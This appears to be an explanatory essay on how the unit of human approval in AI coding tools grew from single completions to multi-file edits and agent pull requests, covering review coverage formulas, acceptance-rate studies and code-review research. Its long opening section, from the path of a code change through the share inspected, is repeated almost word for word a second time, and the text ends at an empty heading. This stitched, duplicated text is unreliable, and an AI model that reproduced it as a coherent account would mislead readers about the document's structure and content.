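# How the unit of human approval in AI coding tools grew from a line of code to a pull request

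## What approving a code change means, and how to measure it

AI coding tools use a language model to write or change software, and nearly all of them let a person accept or reject the result. Programmers had been reviewing one another's code in this way for decades before the tools arrived. Much AI-written code now goes through the same review procedures, so it helps to know how they work and how well they worked when both author and reviewer were human.

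### The path of a code change

A program is a collection of text files, and a change begins when someone edits a few of them. Version-control software shows the edit as a diff, which marks the lines removed and the lines added. The programmer saves the edit as a commit, a snapshot with a name and a short description. The commit doesn't affect anyone else yet. To get it into the main code, the version the whole team shares, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes with a page where colleagues can read the diff and comment on particular lines. Automated checks run on the pull request, including tests, a build (which confirms that the program still assembles) and tools that scan the code for familiar kinds of mistake. A colleague reviews the change and either asks for alterations or approves it. Merging the change makes it part of the main code, and a release delivers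 it to users. If the change causes problems, someone can revert it by making a further change that undoes it.

The details of approval vary by team. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the process at Google, where developers check their own diff and the results of automatic analysis before anyone else sees them. Reviewers then comment, the developer answers or uploads a new version, and a reviewer finally marks the change LGTM, for "looks good to me". GitHub, the code-hosting company, introduced its pull request in 2008, and its article *Code review in the age of AI* describes a merge button that stayed disabled until another developer had approved. That description fits strict teams better than public projects in general. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that about 14% of merged human-written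 pull requests in its sample had no human review. That rate was steady, while the rate for AI agents' pull requests shifted.

The unit of approval is the piece of AI-produced work that a person accepts or rejects in one decision. In 2021 it was typically a completion, a line or sometimes a block of code that the editor suggests in grey at the cursor and the programmer accepts with a key press. Later tools proposed sets of edits across many files. Then came coding agents, models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until they mark a task as done. Some agents stop at a permission prompt, which briefly makes the unit a single action, such as running one command. Others continue without prompts. A background agent works on a remote machine without the developer watching and returns a pull request. By 2026 some teams had adopted an approval policy, written rules that specify which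 changes need human approval and from how many people, and that allow software to approve the rest.

### Four meanings of oversight

Whether oversight weakened as the unit of approval grew depends on what counts as oversight. It can mean how much of a change a person reads, what they read, whether they can judge it, or whether anyone can undo a mistake afterwards. These can change independently, so we may learn little about the others from a study of one.

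How much a person reads before approving a change is hard to observe. The software blogger Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature* that an approval looks the same in a project's history whether the reviewer worked through the change, just opened it and clicked, or never saw it because a rule merged it. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists one standard research measure of coverage, the proportion of changes that had a review at all, but this doesn't show how many lines anyone looked at. Other researchers count comments, which misses reading that produces no comments.

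Eye trackers measure more directly how closely someone reads code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners each review four Python files of roughly 77 lines. They measured how long the eye rested on each passage. They also used the length of the jumps between resting points as a sign of thoroughness, since short jumps go with close reading and long ones with skimming. But more reading is not necessarily better reading. In the eye-tracking experiment in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), the more effective programmers looked at fewer elements of the code. By the end of a task, their eyes had rested on an average of 69% of the words and symbols, and they had skipped what they rated as irrelevant.

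A reviewer might look at the code itself, the running program, a summary, or a list of passed tests. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from code to tests when they believed a patch came from a machine. Their own experiment could not have reproduced this, because it supplied no tests. Humans wrote all of its code, but some passages were falsely labelled as AI output. Participants spent more time on the labelled passages, up to 60% more where the code was complex, and were about as thorough as on the rest. Fourteen of the 32 participants also used the prompt printed in the label, some as a requirement to check the code against and some as background.

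A person can read every line of a change and still be unable to judge it, because much of what they need to know lies outside the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) collects earlier evidence that reviewers often ask about the context a change fits into. One study it cites found that the share of a module's reviewers who lacked expertise in it was strongly related to the module's defects after release. A larger unit of approval tends to affect more of the program, so reviewing it probably requires more knowledge, though a tiny change to an unfamiliar module can be just as hard to judge.

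*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) quotes developers who value small patches partly because they are easier to revert. Reverting restores the code, but not customer records that the faulty version deleted. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili estimate that finding and fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as during requirements and design, or closer to five times as much for small, non-critical systems. Reading less before merging is reasonable for a team whose mistakes are easy to undo, but mostly not for one running a payment system.

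### The share inspected

The amount of reading is the easiest of these to put into a formula. Let S be the number of lines in the unit, v the speed at which the reviewer reads, in lines per hour, and t the time they spend, in hours. The share inspected, the fraction of the accepted work that the person examined before accepting it, is

c = min(1, vt/S)

where the cap at 1 is there because nobody can inspect more than the whole.

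By this measure, the claim that oversight weakens in proportion to the size of the unit holds if review time t stays fixed as S grows beyond vt. Coverage c then falls as 1/S, so a change twice as long gets half the coverage. If t grows in proportion to S, c does not fall. In between, a change four times as long that gets twice the review time has half the coverage, rather than the quarter it would have if the time were fixed. For each generation of tools, we therefore need to find out how much longer people spend reviewing when the unit gets bigger.

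An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. A reviewer reads 300 lines an hour and has 15 minutes for a 600-line change. That is enough for 75 lines, or 12.5%. Suppose the code has one defect per 100 lines, spread evenly, and the reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a defect in a line they read. The 75 lines contain 0.75 of a defect on average, so the reviewer catches 0.45 of the six in the whole change. A full reading would take two hours and catch 3.6. Holding the 15 minutes fixed and varying only the size gives the following, again purely as illustration:

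| Lines in the unit | Share inspected | Defects present | Defects caught | Defects missed | Time for a full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 15 minutes |
| 150 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 30 minutes |
| 600 | 12.5% | 6 | 0.45 | 5.55 | 2 hours |
| 2,400 | 3.1% | 24 | 0.45 | 23.55 | 8 hours |

The number caught never changes. A reviewer in this position is doing the same work as before, and all the additional defects go through.

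The assumed speed comes from a study of code review at Cisco, the network-equipment company, where engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Some researchers consider anything above 200 lines an hour hasty. The assumed detection rate of 60% is the median that Boehm and Basili give for peer review, from studies that ranged between 31% and 93%. Combining the two probably overstates how many defects a reviewer would catch. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) has measurements from three organisations, all of which inspected more slowly than 300 lines an hour. Peer inspection in one removed 68% of the defects present, at about 214 lines an hour. The second removed 65% at 64 lines an hour and the third only 37% at 161, so a lot besides speed evidently matters. The assumed one defect per 100 lines is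 low for new code, for which AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an account of the Cisco study, gives five or more as typical. Using a higher figure would increase the defects caught and missed by the same factor, so the percentages would not change.

A more serious difficulty is that reading speed affects the chance of spotting an error. Our reviewer could in theory bring c back up to 1 by reading all 600 lines in the 15 minutes, at 2,400 lines an hour. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports measurements from 1991 in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. That works out to between five and a half and seven errors an hour at every speed. Other figures in the same compilation are less regular, so I would not rely on that rate being constant, but if it is roughly constant, the time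 spent on a review is a better guide to what it will find than the number of lines covered.

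## What approving a code change means, and how to measure it

AI coding tools use a language model to write or change software, and nearly all of them have a person accept or reject the result. Programmers had been accepting or rejecting one another's code for decades before these tools existed. Much AI-written code now goes through the review procedures they developed, so it helps to know how those procedures work and how well they worked when both author and reviewer were human.

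### The path of a code change

A program is a collection of text files, and a change begins when someone edits a few of them. Version-control software compares the old text with the new and shows the lines removed and added in a diff. The programmer saves the edit as a commit, a snapshot with a name and a short description. At this point the change affects nobody else. To get it into the main code, the version the whole team shares, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a page where colleagues can read the diff and comment on particular lines. Automated checks then run on it, including tests, a build (which confirms that the program still assembles) and tools that scan the code for common kinds of mistake. A colleague reviews the change and either asks for alterations or approves it. Merging the change adds it to the main code, and a release delivers it to users.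 If it causes problems, someone can revert it by making another change that undoes it.

The approval process varies by team. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works at Google. Developers check their own diff and the results of automatic analysis before anyone else sees them. Reviewers then comment, the developer replies or uploads a new version, and a reviewer finally marks the change LGTM, for "looks good to me". GitHub introduced its pull request in 2008, and its article *Code review in the age of AI* describes a merge button that stayed disabled until another developer had approved. That description fits strict teams better than public projects in general. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that about 14% of merged human-written pull requests in its sample had no human review. That rate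 was steady, while the rate for AI agents' pull requests shifted.

The unit of approval is the piece of AI-produced work that a person accepts or rejects in one decision. In 2021 it was typically a completion, which is a line or sometimes a block of code that the editor suggests in grey at the cursor and the programmer accepts with a key press. Later tools proposed sets of edits across many files. Coding agents came next. These are models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until they determine that the task is done. Some stop at a permission prompt, where the unit is a single action such as running one command, while others continue without stopping for approval. A background agent works on a remote machine without the developer watching and returns a whole pull request. By 2026 some teams had adopted an approval policy, a set of written rules that specify which changes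 need human approval and from how many people, and that let software approve the rest.

### Four meanings of oversight

Whether oversight weakened as the unit of approval grew depends on what counts as oversight. It can mean how much of a change a person reads, what they read, whether they can judge it, or whether anyone can undo a mistake afterwards. Each of these can change independently, so a study of one may reveal little about the others.

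How much of a change a reviewer reads is hard to observe. As the software blogger Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature*, an approval looks the same in a project's history whether the reviewer followed the change through, opened it and clicked approve, or never saw it because a rule merged it. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that one common measure of coverage is the proportion of changes that had any review, which does not show how many lines anyone looked at. Other researchers count comments, which misses reviewers who read without commenting.

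Eye trackers come closer to measuring how carefully a reviewer reads. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners each review four Python files of roughly 77 lines. They measured how long the reviewers' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points, taking short jumps as a sign of close reading and long ones as a sign of skimming. But reading more of the code is not necessarily better. In the eye-tracking experiment of *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), the more effective programmers looked at fewer elements of the code. By the end of a task, their eyes had rested on an average of 69% of the words and symbols, and they had skipped what they rated as irrelevant.

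A reviewer might look at the code itself, the running program, a summary, or the test results. Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from code to tests when they believed that a patch came from a machine. Khojah and colleagues' own experiment could not have reproduced this shift because it supplied no tests. People wrote all of the code in it, but false labels presented some passages as AI output. Participants spent more time on the labelled passages, up to 60% more where the code was complex, and reviewed them about as thoroughly as the rest. Fourteen of the 32 participants also used the prompt shown in the label, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as background.

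A person can read every line of a change and still be unable to judge it, because much of what they need to know lies outside it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) collects earlier evidence of this. Reviewers ask about the context a change fits into, and one study found that the share of a module's reviewers who lacked expertise in it was strongly related to its defects after release. A larger unit of approval tends to reach into more of the program, so reviewers probably need to know more to judge it, though a tiny change to an unfamiliar module can be just as hard to judge.

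*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites developers who value small patches partly because they are easier to revert. Reverting restores the code, but it does not bring back customer records that the faulty version deleted. Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) estimates that finding and fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as doing so during requirements and design, but closer to five times as much for small, non-critical systems. A team has a decent reason to read less before merging if its mistakes are easy to reverse, which is mostly not the case for a payment system.

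### The share inspected

The amount of reading is the easiest of these to put into a formula. Let S be the number of lines in the unit, v the speed at which the reviewer reads, in lines per hour, and t the time they spend, in hours. The share inspected, the fraction of the accepted work that the person examined before accepting it, is

c = min(1, vt/S)

where the cap at 1 is there because nobody can inspect more than the whole.

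This makes precise the claim that oversight weakens in proportion to the size of the unit. The claim holds if t stays fixed while S grows beyond vt, because c then falls as 1/S and a change twice as long gets half the coverage. If t grows in step with S, c does not fall. In an intermediate case, a reviewer who spends twice as long on a change four times the length ends up with half the coverage. With no extra time, coverage would fall to a quarter. For each generation of tools, we therefore need to know how much longer people spend reviewing when the unit gets bigger.

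An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. A reviewer reads 300 lines an hour and has 15 minutes for a 600-line change. That is enough for 75 lines, or 12.5%. Suppose the code has one defect per 100 lines, evenly distributed, and the reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a defect in a line they read. The 75 lines contain 0.75 of a defect on average, so the reviewer catches 0.45 of the six in the whole change. A full reading would take two hours and catch 3.6. Holding the 15 minutes fixed and varying only the size gives the following, again purely as illustration:

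| Lines in the unit | Share inspected | Defects present | Defects caught | Defects missed | Time for a full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 15 minutes |
| 150 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 30 minutes |
| 600 | 12.5% | 6 | 0.45 | 5.55 | 2 hours |
| 2,400 | 3.1% | 24 | 0.45 | 23.55 | 8 hours |

The number caught never changes. A reviewer in this position is doing the same work as before, and all the additional defects go through.

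The assumed reviewing speed comes from a study of code review at Cisco, the network-equipment company, where engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Some researchers consider anything above 200 lines an hour hasty. The 60% is the median that Boehm and Basili give for peer review, from studies that ranged between 31% and 93%. Combining that speed with that percentage probably overstates the share of defects a reviewer would catch. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports measurements from three organisations that all inspected more slowly than 300 lines an hour. Peer inspection removed 68% of the defects present at about 214 lines an hour in one, 65% at 64 lines an hour in another, and 37% at 161 lines an hour in the third, so evidently a lot besides speed matters. The assumed one defect per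 100 lines is low for new code; AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an account of the Cisco study, gives five or more as typical. Using a higher figure would increase the numbers of defects caught and missed in the same proportion, so the percentages would not change.

A more serious difficulty is that reading speed affects the chance of spotting an error. The reviewer in the example could in theory get c back up to 1 by reading all 600 lines in the 15 minutes, at 2,400 lines an hour. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports measurements from 1991 in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. That is between five and a half and seven errors an hour at each speed. Other figures in the same compilation are less regular, so the constancy may be partly luck, but if it is even roughly right,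 the hours spent predict what a review will find better than the lines covered.

The formula also treats all lines as equal, but reviewers do not spread their attention evenly. The usual tools list the files in a change alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that files further down the list get fewer comments, based on 219,476 pull requests. They then gave 106 developers a five-file change with two defects planted in it. Developers had 64% lower odds of finding an unchecked corner case when its file came last than when it came first, but position made no difference for a missing "break" statement. Defects are also spread unevenly. Boehm and Basili estimate that about 80% of them occur in 20% of a program's modules, so a reviewer who knows where defects usually occur can do much better than c suggests.

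### Review before coding agents

Human review of human code was already partial, and had become more so over time. The inspections Fagan described in 1976 were planned meetings where authors and reviewers went through the code together. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts that on the IBM system he studied, these inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines, compared with 8 for unit tests. Most organisations later settled for a lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read the diff at their own desks.

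Approval in the lighter kind of review never quite guaranteed that the code worked, because this review has purposes other than catching bugs. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced it mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. When the researchers surveyed 44 engineers about a recent change of theirs, two said that the comments had found a bug. In the studies that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites, most of what reviewers find concerns how easy the code is to understand and change later.

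Small changes made thorough reading feasible at Google. In the company's records of about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016, the median change modified 24 lines, and about 90% of changes modified fewer than ten files. At 300 lines an hour, 24 lines take about five minutes to read. A single reviewer usually approved each change, and developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. Google strongly encouraged small changes, so in terms of the formula, it kept c high by keeping S low.

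The best-known figures on review size come from Cisco. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers of its conferencing software reviewed every change before it went in, and SmartBear, whose review tool they used, analysed 2,500 of the reviews. According to an AgileConnection article, the number of defects found per line dropped sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, or 400 at most, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. The two-hour reading in the example above breaks both limits, so its figure of 3.6 defects is optimistic. The article also concludes that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

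These results are old and come from a company with a product to sell. They are also ambiguous, since defects found per line can fall because the reviewer is tired or because large changes have fewer defects per line to begin with. A similar ambiguity arose in the roughly 15% of reviews where the author had annotated the change beforehand, which turned up hardly any defects. Perhaps the authors had noticed their own mistakes while explaining the code, or perhaps the reviewers had merely checked that the code matched the explanation. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes. That conclusion would need to be checked again when a model writes both the code and the explanation.

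Newer work supports the idea that attention thins out, but complicates the advice to keep changes small. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests of two or more files. Each additional file cut the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to roughly 60% for ten additional files. But the files most often involved in later bug fixes came from the smallest and largest pull requests. The rate was above 60% for pull requests of two or three files, 35% for those of ten, and above 59% for those of more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. The associations are weak, and the bug measure is crude because it takes files that the next pull request modified again and counts 57% of them as buggy. Still, the study is some evidence against assuming that a smaller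 unit is always safer.

Many approvals were probably close to a formality. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) describes senior developers in industry who ignored the official process, or accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process." In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024), Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün examined a subset of pull requests from five large projects and found that 64.7% had gone through review without a single comment. Reviewers may still have read the code, since a correct 24-line change may need no remark, and at Google too most changes drew no comment beyond the approval. But when Gön and colleagues checked reviews by hand, superficial approval was 3.5 times as frequent in those without comments as in those with them. Pull requests without comments also tended to collect more commits after approval, so teams merged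 some code that the approval had not covered. The study found no significant difference in how often the associated issues were reopened.

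## GitHub Copilot's early completions: accepting a line or a block

GitHub launched Copilot in June 2021, and within about two years millions of programmers were getting code suggestions from it in their editors. They accepted or rejected each suggestion in seconds, and because the editor logs these decisions, companies could count acceptances on a very large scale. The logs do not record whether anyone read the code. Evidence about reading comes from much smaller studies in which researchers watched people work.

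### How a completion reaches the screen

The Copilot extension waits for a suitable moment, typically a pause in typing, and avoids points such as the middle of a word. It then sends some of the surrounding code to a language model on a remote server, and the model returns a likely continuation. As Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, the extension drops the request if the programmer has already moved on. Otherwise it decides how much of the reply to show and displays that text in grey at the cursor.

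*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the choices programmers had in the August 2022 version of Copilot. Tab accepted a suggestion, Escape or typing anything different rejected it, and another shortcut cycled through up to three alternatives. In GitHub's example, a programmer types the opening of a function called CalculateDaysBetweenDates and the whole body appears in grey. Programmers can also accept part of a suggestion. In August 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced Visual Studio shortcuts for accepting a completion one word or one line at a time, and in one editor that GitHub supports, Tab accepts only the first line.

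The (human) programmer inspects a short piece of code before it enters the file they are working on. Rejection is the default, since ignoring the suggestion and typing on rejects it. Over about four weeks, the average user in Ziegler and colleagues' data reached about 13,100 points where a suggestion might have been appropriate, saw about 1,870 suggestions and accepted about 500. Accepted code still had to go through the team's usual steps before merging, so a careless key press alone did not put anything into the main code.

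### From a line to a block to an edit elsewhere

Copilot could suggest whole functions from the start, but some other tools, such as Meta's internal CodeCompose, began with single lines. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar et al., 2024) describes how Meta extended CodeCompose to blocks from mid-June 2023. Early users complained that long suggestions pushed their existing code around the screen. Meta therefore limited automatic multi-line suggestions to a few positions, mainly the end of the innermost block of code the programmer was working in, and cut each suggestion off where that block ended. Any further keystroke discarded a suggestion that had not yet appeared, so engineers also reduced the typical wait from 2 seconds to 0.75.

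Multi-line suggestions made up 16% of the suggestions shown but 42% of the characters that programmers accepted. Programmers accepted single-line and multi-line suggestions at about the same rate, 29% of each kind. These figures imply that one key press approved nearly four times as much code, on average, when the suggestion was multi-line. Dunay and colleagues note that a block takes more mental effort to review than a line, but they did not measure reading time, so their data can't show whether review time grew in proportion to the amount of code.

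In February 2025 GitHub launched next edit suggestions, which predict a change from the programmer's recent edits and may place it on another line of the file. The programmer now has to look away from the cursor and check what the edit removes as well as what it adds. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, but the results were poor because pull requests omit the intermediate edits that lead to the finished change. By November 2025 the company was working on suggestions that would span several files. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* still describes the same options for completions and next edit suggestions: accept the suggestion, accept part of it or keep typing.

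### What an acceptance rate measures

GitHub recommended acceptance rate as a measure of Copilot's value after a study by Ziegler and colleagues, all GitHub employees. In early 2022 they emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage records. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, including that Copilot helped them finish tasks faster and that it made coding less frustrating. The researchers averaged the answers into a productivity score and looked for the usage measure that best predicted it.

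Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the score, but at 0.24 the relationship was weak and accounted for only about 6% of the variation between respondents. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. The researchers also tracked what happened to completions after users accepted them, and were surprised that this predicted the score less well. They counted a completion as mostly unchanged if less than a third of it was edited.

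| Time after acceptance | Accepted completions unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Correlation between unchanged share and productivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% | 0.06 |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% | 0.04 |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% | 0.02 |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% | 0.00 |

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a template programmers can tinker with may be more useful than a correct but obvious line. This plausibly explains why people felt productive, but it makes acceptance a poor sign of approval. Programmers had altered more than a third of accepted completions within 30 seconds, so pressing Tab often meant only that they thought the code was worth working on. Leaving a completion unchanged does not show that they had checked it either, because they may not have read it.

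Later acceptance rates were similar. In 2023 GitHub reported about 30% across 934,533 users. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes Copilot's use by more than 400 developers at a business-data company. Over 26 days in late 2024 they accepted 33% of suggestions, which averaged 2.8 lines, but only 20% of the suggested lines. Either longer suggestions were accepted less often or developers often kept only part of a suggestion. The usual rate doesn't show this difference, because it counts a partial acceptance as a full one and a one-line suggestion the same as a hundred-line one. The developers liked Copilot, and 90% of survey respondents said it saved them time, though they had to do extra checking because it handled the company's own business logic poorly.

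A company can also raise its acceptance rate without improving its suggestions, by hiding those that programmers are likely to reject. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict rejections, using 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. In a test on past data, the model could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. The researchers calculate that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect that figure is too high. The proportions they give imply about 38%, which is still a large rise with the same programmers and the same code.

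Something similar may have happened with next edit suggestions. In GitHub's tests, the May 2025 release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than the version then in use and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. If the rate is per suggestion shown, the number of accepted edits hardly changed. The November release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher rate, which works out to slightly fewer accepted edits. Programmers probably benefited from fewer interruptions, but they were not approving more code.

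GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, acknowledges that the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and later realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how many characters programmers accept and keep. An early attempt at retraining caused the opposite problem, longer completions padded with comments.

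### Accepting first and checking later

Mozannar and colleagues (2022) studied what programmers do between seeing a suggestion and acting on it. They gave 21 programmers tasks of up to 20 minutes, then had each programmer watch a recording of their session and label what they had been doing at each point. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%.

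The participants often accepted a suggestion intending to finish checking it afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues counted 61 such cases. Some programmers wanted to see the code with the editor's usual colouring, which grey text lacks. Others were waiting for the rest of the code. In one example, Copilot wrote a class line by line, and an early line called a function that only a later suggestion would supply. A programmer in that position accepts several suggestions before reviewing them together, so each approval covers less code than the review does.

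Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first. When they accepted a suggestion before checking it, they went back to check it immediately about half the time. They spent an average of 15 seconds checking each of these suggestions, but timing them only until they pressed the key to accept would have given about three seconds. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that accepting suggestions before checking them inflates acceptance rates, and recommend counting the suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes.

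When programmers did check a suggestion first, they spent about four seconds before deciding and seven in total. These suggestions averaged about 70 characters, perhaps two lines. Reviewing two lines would take 24 seconds at the 300 lines an hour recommended from the Cisco study, though the comparison is a little unfair because someone continuing their own train of thought needs less time than a reviewer who is new to the code.

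Rejections are also hard to interpret. Participants accepted only 7% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing new code. They mostly kept typing without stopping to look, which the log records as a rejection.

A stricter definition of acceptance can correct for some of this. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) covers a completion tool for Ansible, a language for automating computer set-up. Users accepted 65.9% of the tool's suggestions, but the figure fell to 49.1% after the researchers excluded those in which users then changed half or more of the text.

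How closely programmers check a suggestion also depends on whether they already know what they want. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers and identified two ways of working, which they call acceleration and exploration. In acceleration, the programmer knows what code to write next and uses Copilot to type it faster. Participants working this way glanced at a suggestion for the function names or control structure they expected, and one described comparing it with a mental picture. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find an approach. Participants working this way read suggestions line by line, looked up documentation and sometimes ran the code.

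In acceleration, a quick glance may be enough because the programmer can compare the suggestion with the answer they expected. In exploration, the programmer has more to read and knows less about how to judge it. One participant could not finish a task because Copilot's code opened a file as read-only when the program needed to write to it. The participant spent a long time on an unrelated fix and never found the fault. Another said that generated code was harder to debug than their own.

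Programmers also reacted differently to long suggestions in acceleration and in exploration. In acceleration, one participant dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds, and several said that long suggestions broke their concentration. In exploration, one accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. Barke and colleagues saw others accept a large block early on and then repair it piece by piece, or delete everything except its structure. These programmers accepted suggestions to get a draft into the file that they could work on.

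### Whether longer suggestions are accepted less often

Longer suggestions have more places to be wrong, so programmers might accept them less often. Mozannar and colleagues tested whether choosing the suggestions most likely to be accepted would favour short ones. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible point, and scored the fragments with a model trained on Copilot users' decisions. When the model was given the problem description and at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment came from the first fifth of the full answer in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it was just the first word or symbol. Short fragments were not favoured when the model had only the description, and the result may partly reflect the short suggestions in the training data.

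Direct comparisons give weaker evidence that length affects acceptance. Meta found equal acceptance rates for lines and blocks, though it showed blocks only where they were likely to fit. At Zoominfo, suggestions in the programming language Go were the longest, averaging over six lines, and had the highest acceptance rate, but there were few of them. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, using about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ significantly in lines or characters. The researchers disregarded very small differences, so length could still have a slight effect.

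One reason length may matter so little is that a long suggestion costs more to check but also saves more typing. Mozannar and colleagues express the trade-off as a threshold. A suggestion is worth showing only if the chance that the programmer accepts it is at least

p* = (V + L) / (W − E)

where V is the time to check the suggestion, L the time spent waiting for it, W the time to write the code by hand after rejecting it, and E the time to edit it after accepting it. The formula assumes that W is greater than E.

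Suppose, as an invented example, that a line takes 4 seconds to check, 20 to write and 5 to edit, with no wait. The threshold is 4/15, or about 27%. A block that takes five times as long to check, write and edit has the same threshold. But if the programmer skims the block in 4 seconds, the threshold drops to 4/75, or about 5%, which makes showing long suggestions seem much more worthwhile. The formula counts only the programmer's time on the task, so a defect missed in skimming doesn't affect the result unless it adds editing time.

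The developer's history mattered more than length in the 2026 study. Suggestions tended to be accepted more often when the developer or the project had a record of accepting them. Jiang and colleagues built a predictor from these histories and the editor version, without any information about the suggestion itself. It was right 92% of the time on a test set split evenly between acceptances and rejections. A record of frequent acceptance might mean that the tool suits a developer's work or that the developer checks very little, and the logs don't show which.

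The content of the suggestion mattered more in Mozannar and colleagues' earlier Copilot data. Their predictor scored nearly 0.8 with details of the suggestion and 0.63 without them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results may differ partly because one of the 2026 predictor's two most important inputs was the editor version. This was a proxy for the version of the underlying model, so it gave the predictor some indirect information about the quality of the code.

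## Cursor and Copilot Edits: accepting changes across several files

Completions suit changes in one place, but many changes involve several places. Adding a question to a sign-up form, for instance, may require edits to the page, the code that checks the answers and the database. In 2024 Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and GitHub Copilot both began to make changes like this from a written instruction. The unit of approval became a set of edits across several files. By 2026 Cursor also had a setting that kept the edits without the user's approval.

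### From an instruction to a set of edits

Cursor's multi-file tool, Composer, first appeared as an experimental option in version 0.37, according to Cursor's *Changelog*. Cursor turned it on by default in version 0.40, which users were discussing by 7 September 2024, according to dates on the forum page *Can't find the Code Review*. GitHub released a preview of multi-file editing for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free code editor, on 29 October 2024. Microsoft's *Iterate across multiple files more efficiently with GitHub Copilot Edits* (2025) introduced a preview for Visual Studio, the company's larger programming package, on 28 January 2025.

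In the first version of Copilot Edits, the user chose which files the tool could change. *Introducing Copilot Edits (preview)* (Nikolic, 2024) calls these files the working set. Files open in the editor joined it automatically, and the user could add others. The user then typed an instruction, such as adding a navigation bar to every page. A large language model drafted the edits, and a second, faster model placed them in the files, where the user could accept or discard each one. Copilot could propose new files, but it did not change existing files outside the working set, so the user knew in advance which ones it might edit.

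That changed when the tools became agents. Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* announced an early agent that could find relevant files and run terminal commands. GitHub added an agent mode to Copilot Edits on 6 February 2025. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) explains that Copilot decides which files to change in this mode. Users now had to find the edits as well as check whether they were right.

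The edits also arrived faster than anyone could read them. With version 2.0, Cursor reused the name Composer for its own coding model, which finished most turns in under 30 seconds. A reviewer reading at the Cisco study's rate of 300 lines an hour would cover two or three lines in that time.

### Keeping, undoing and keeping everything

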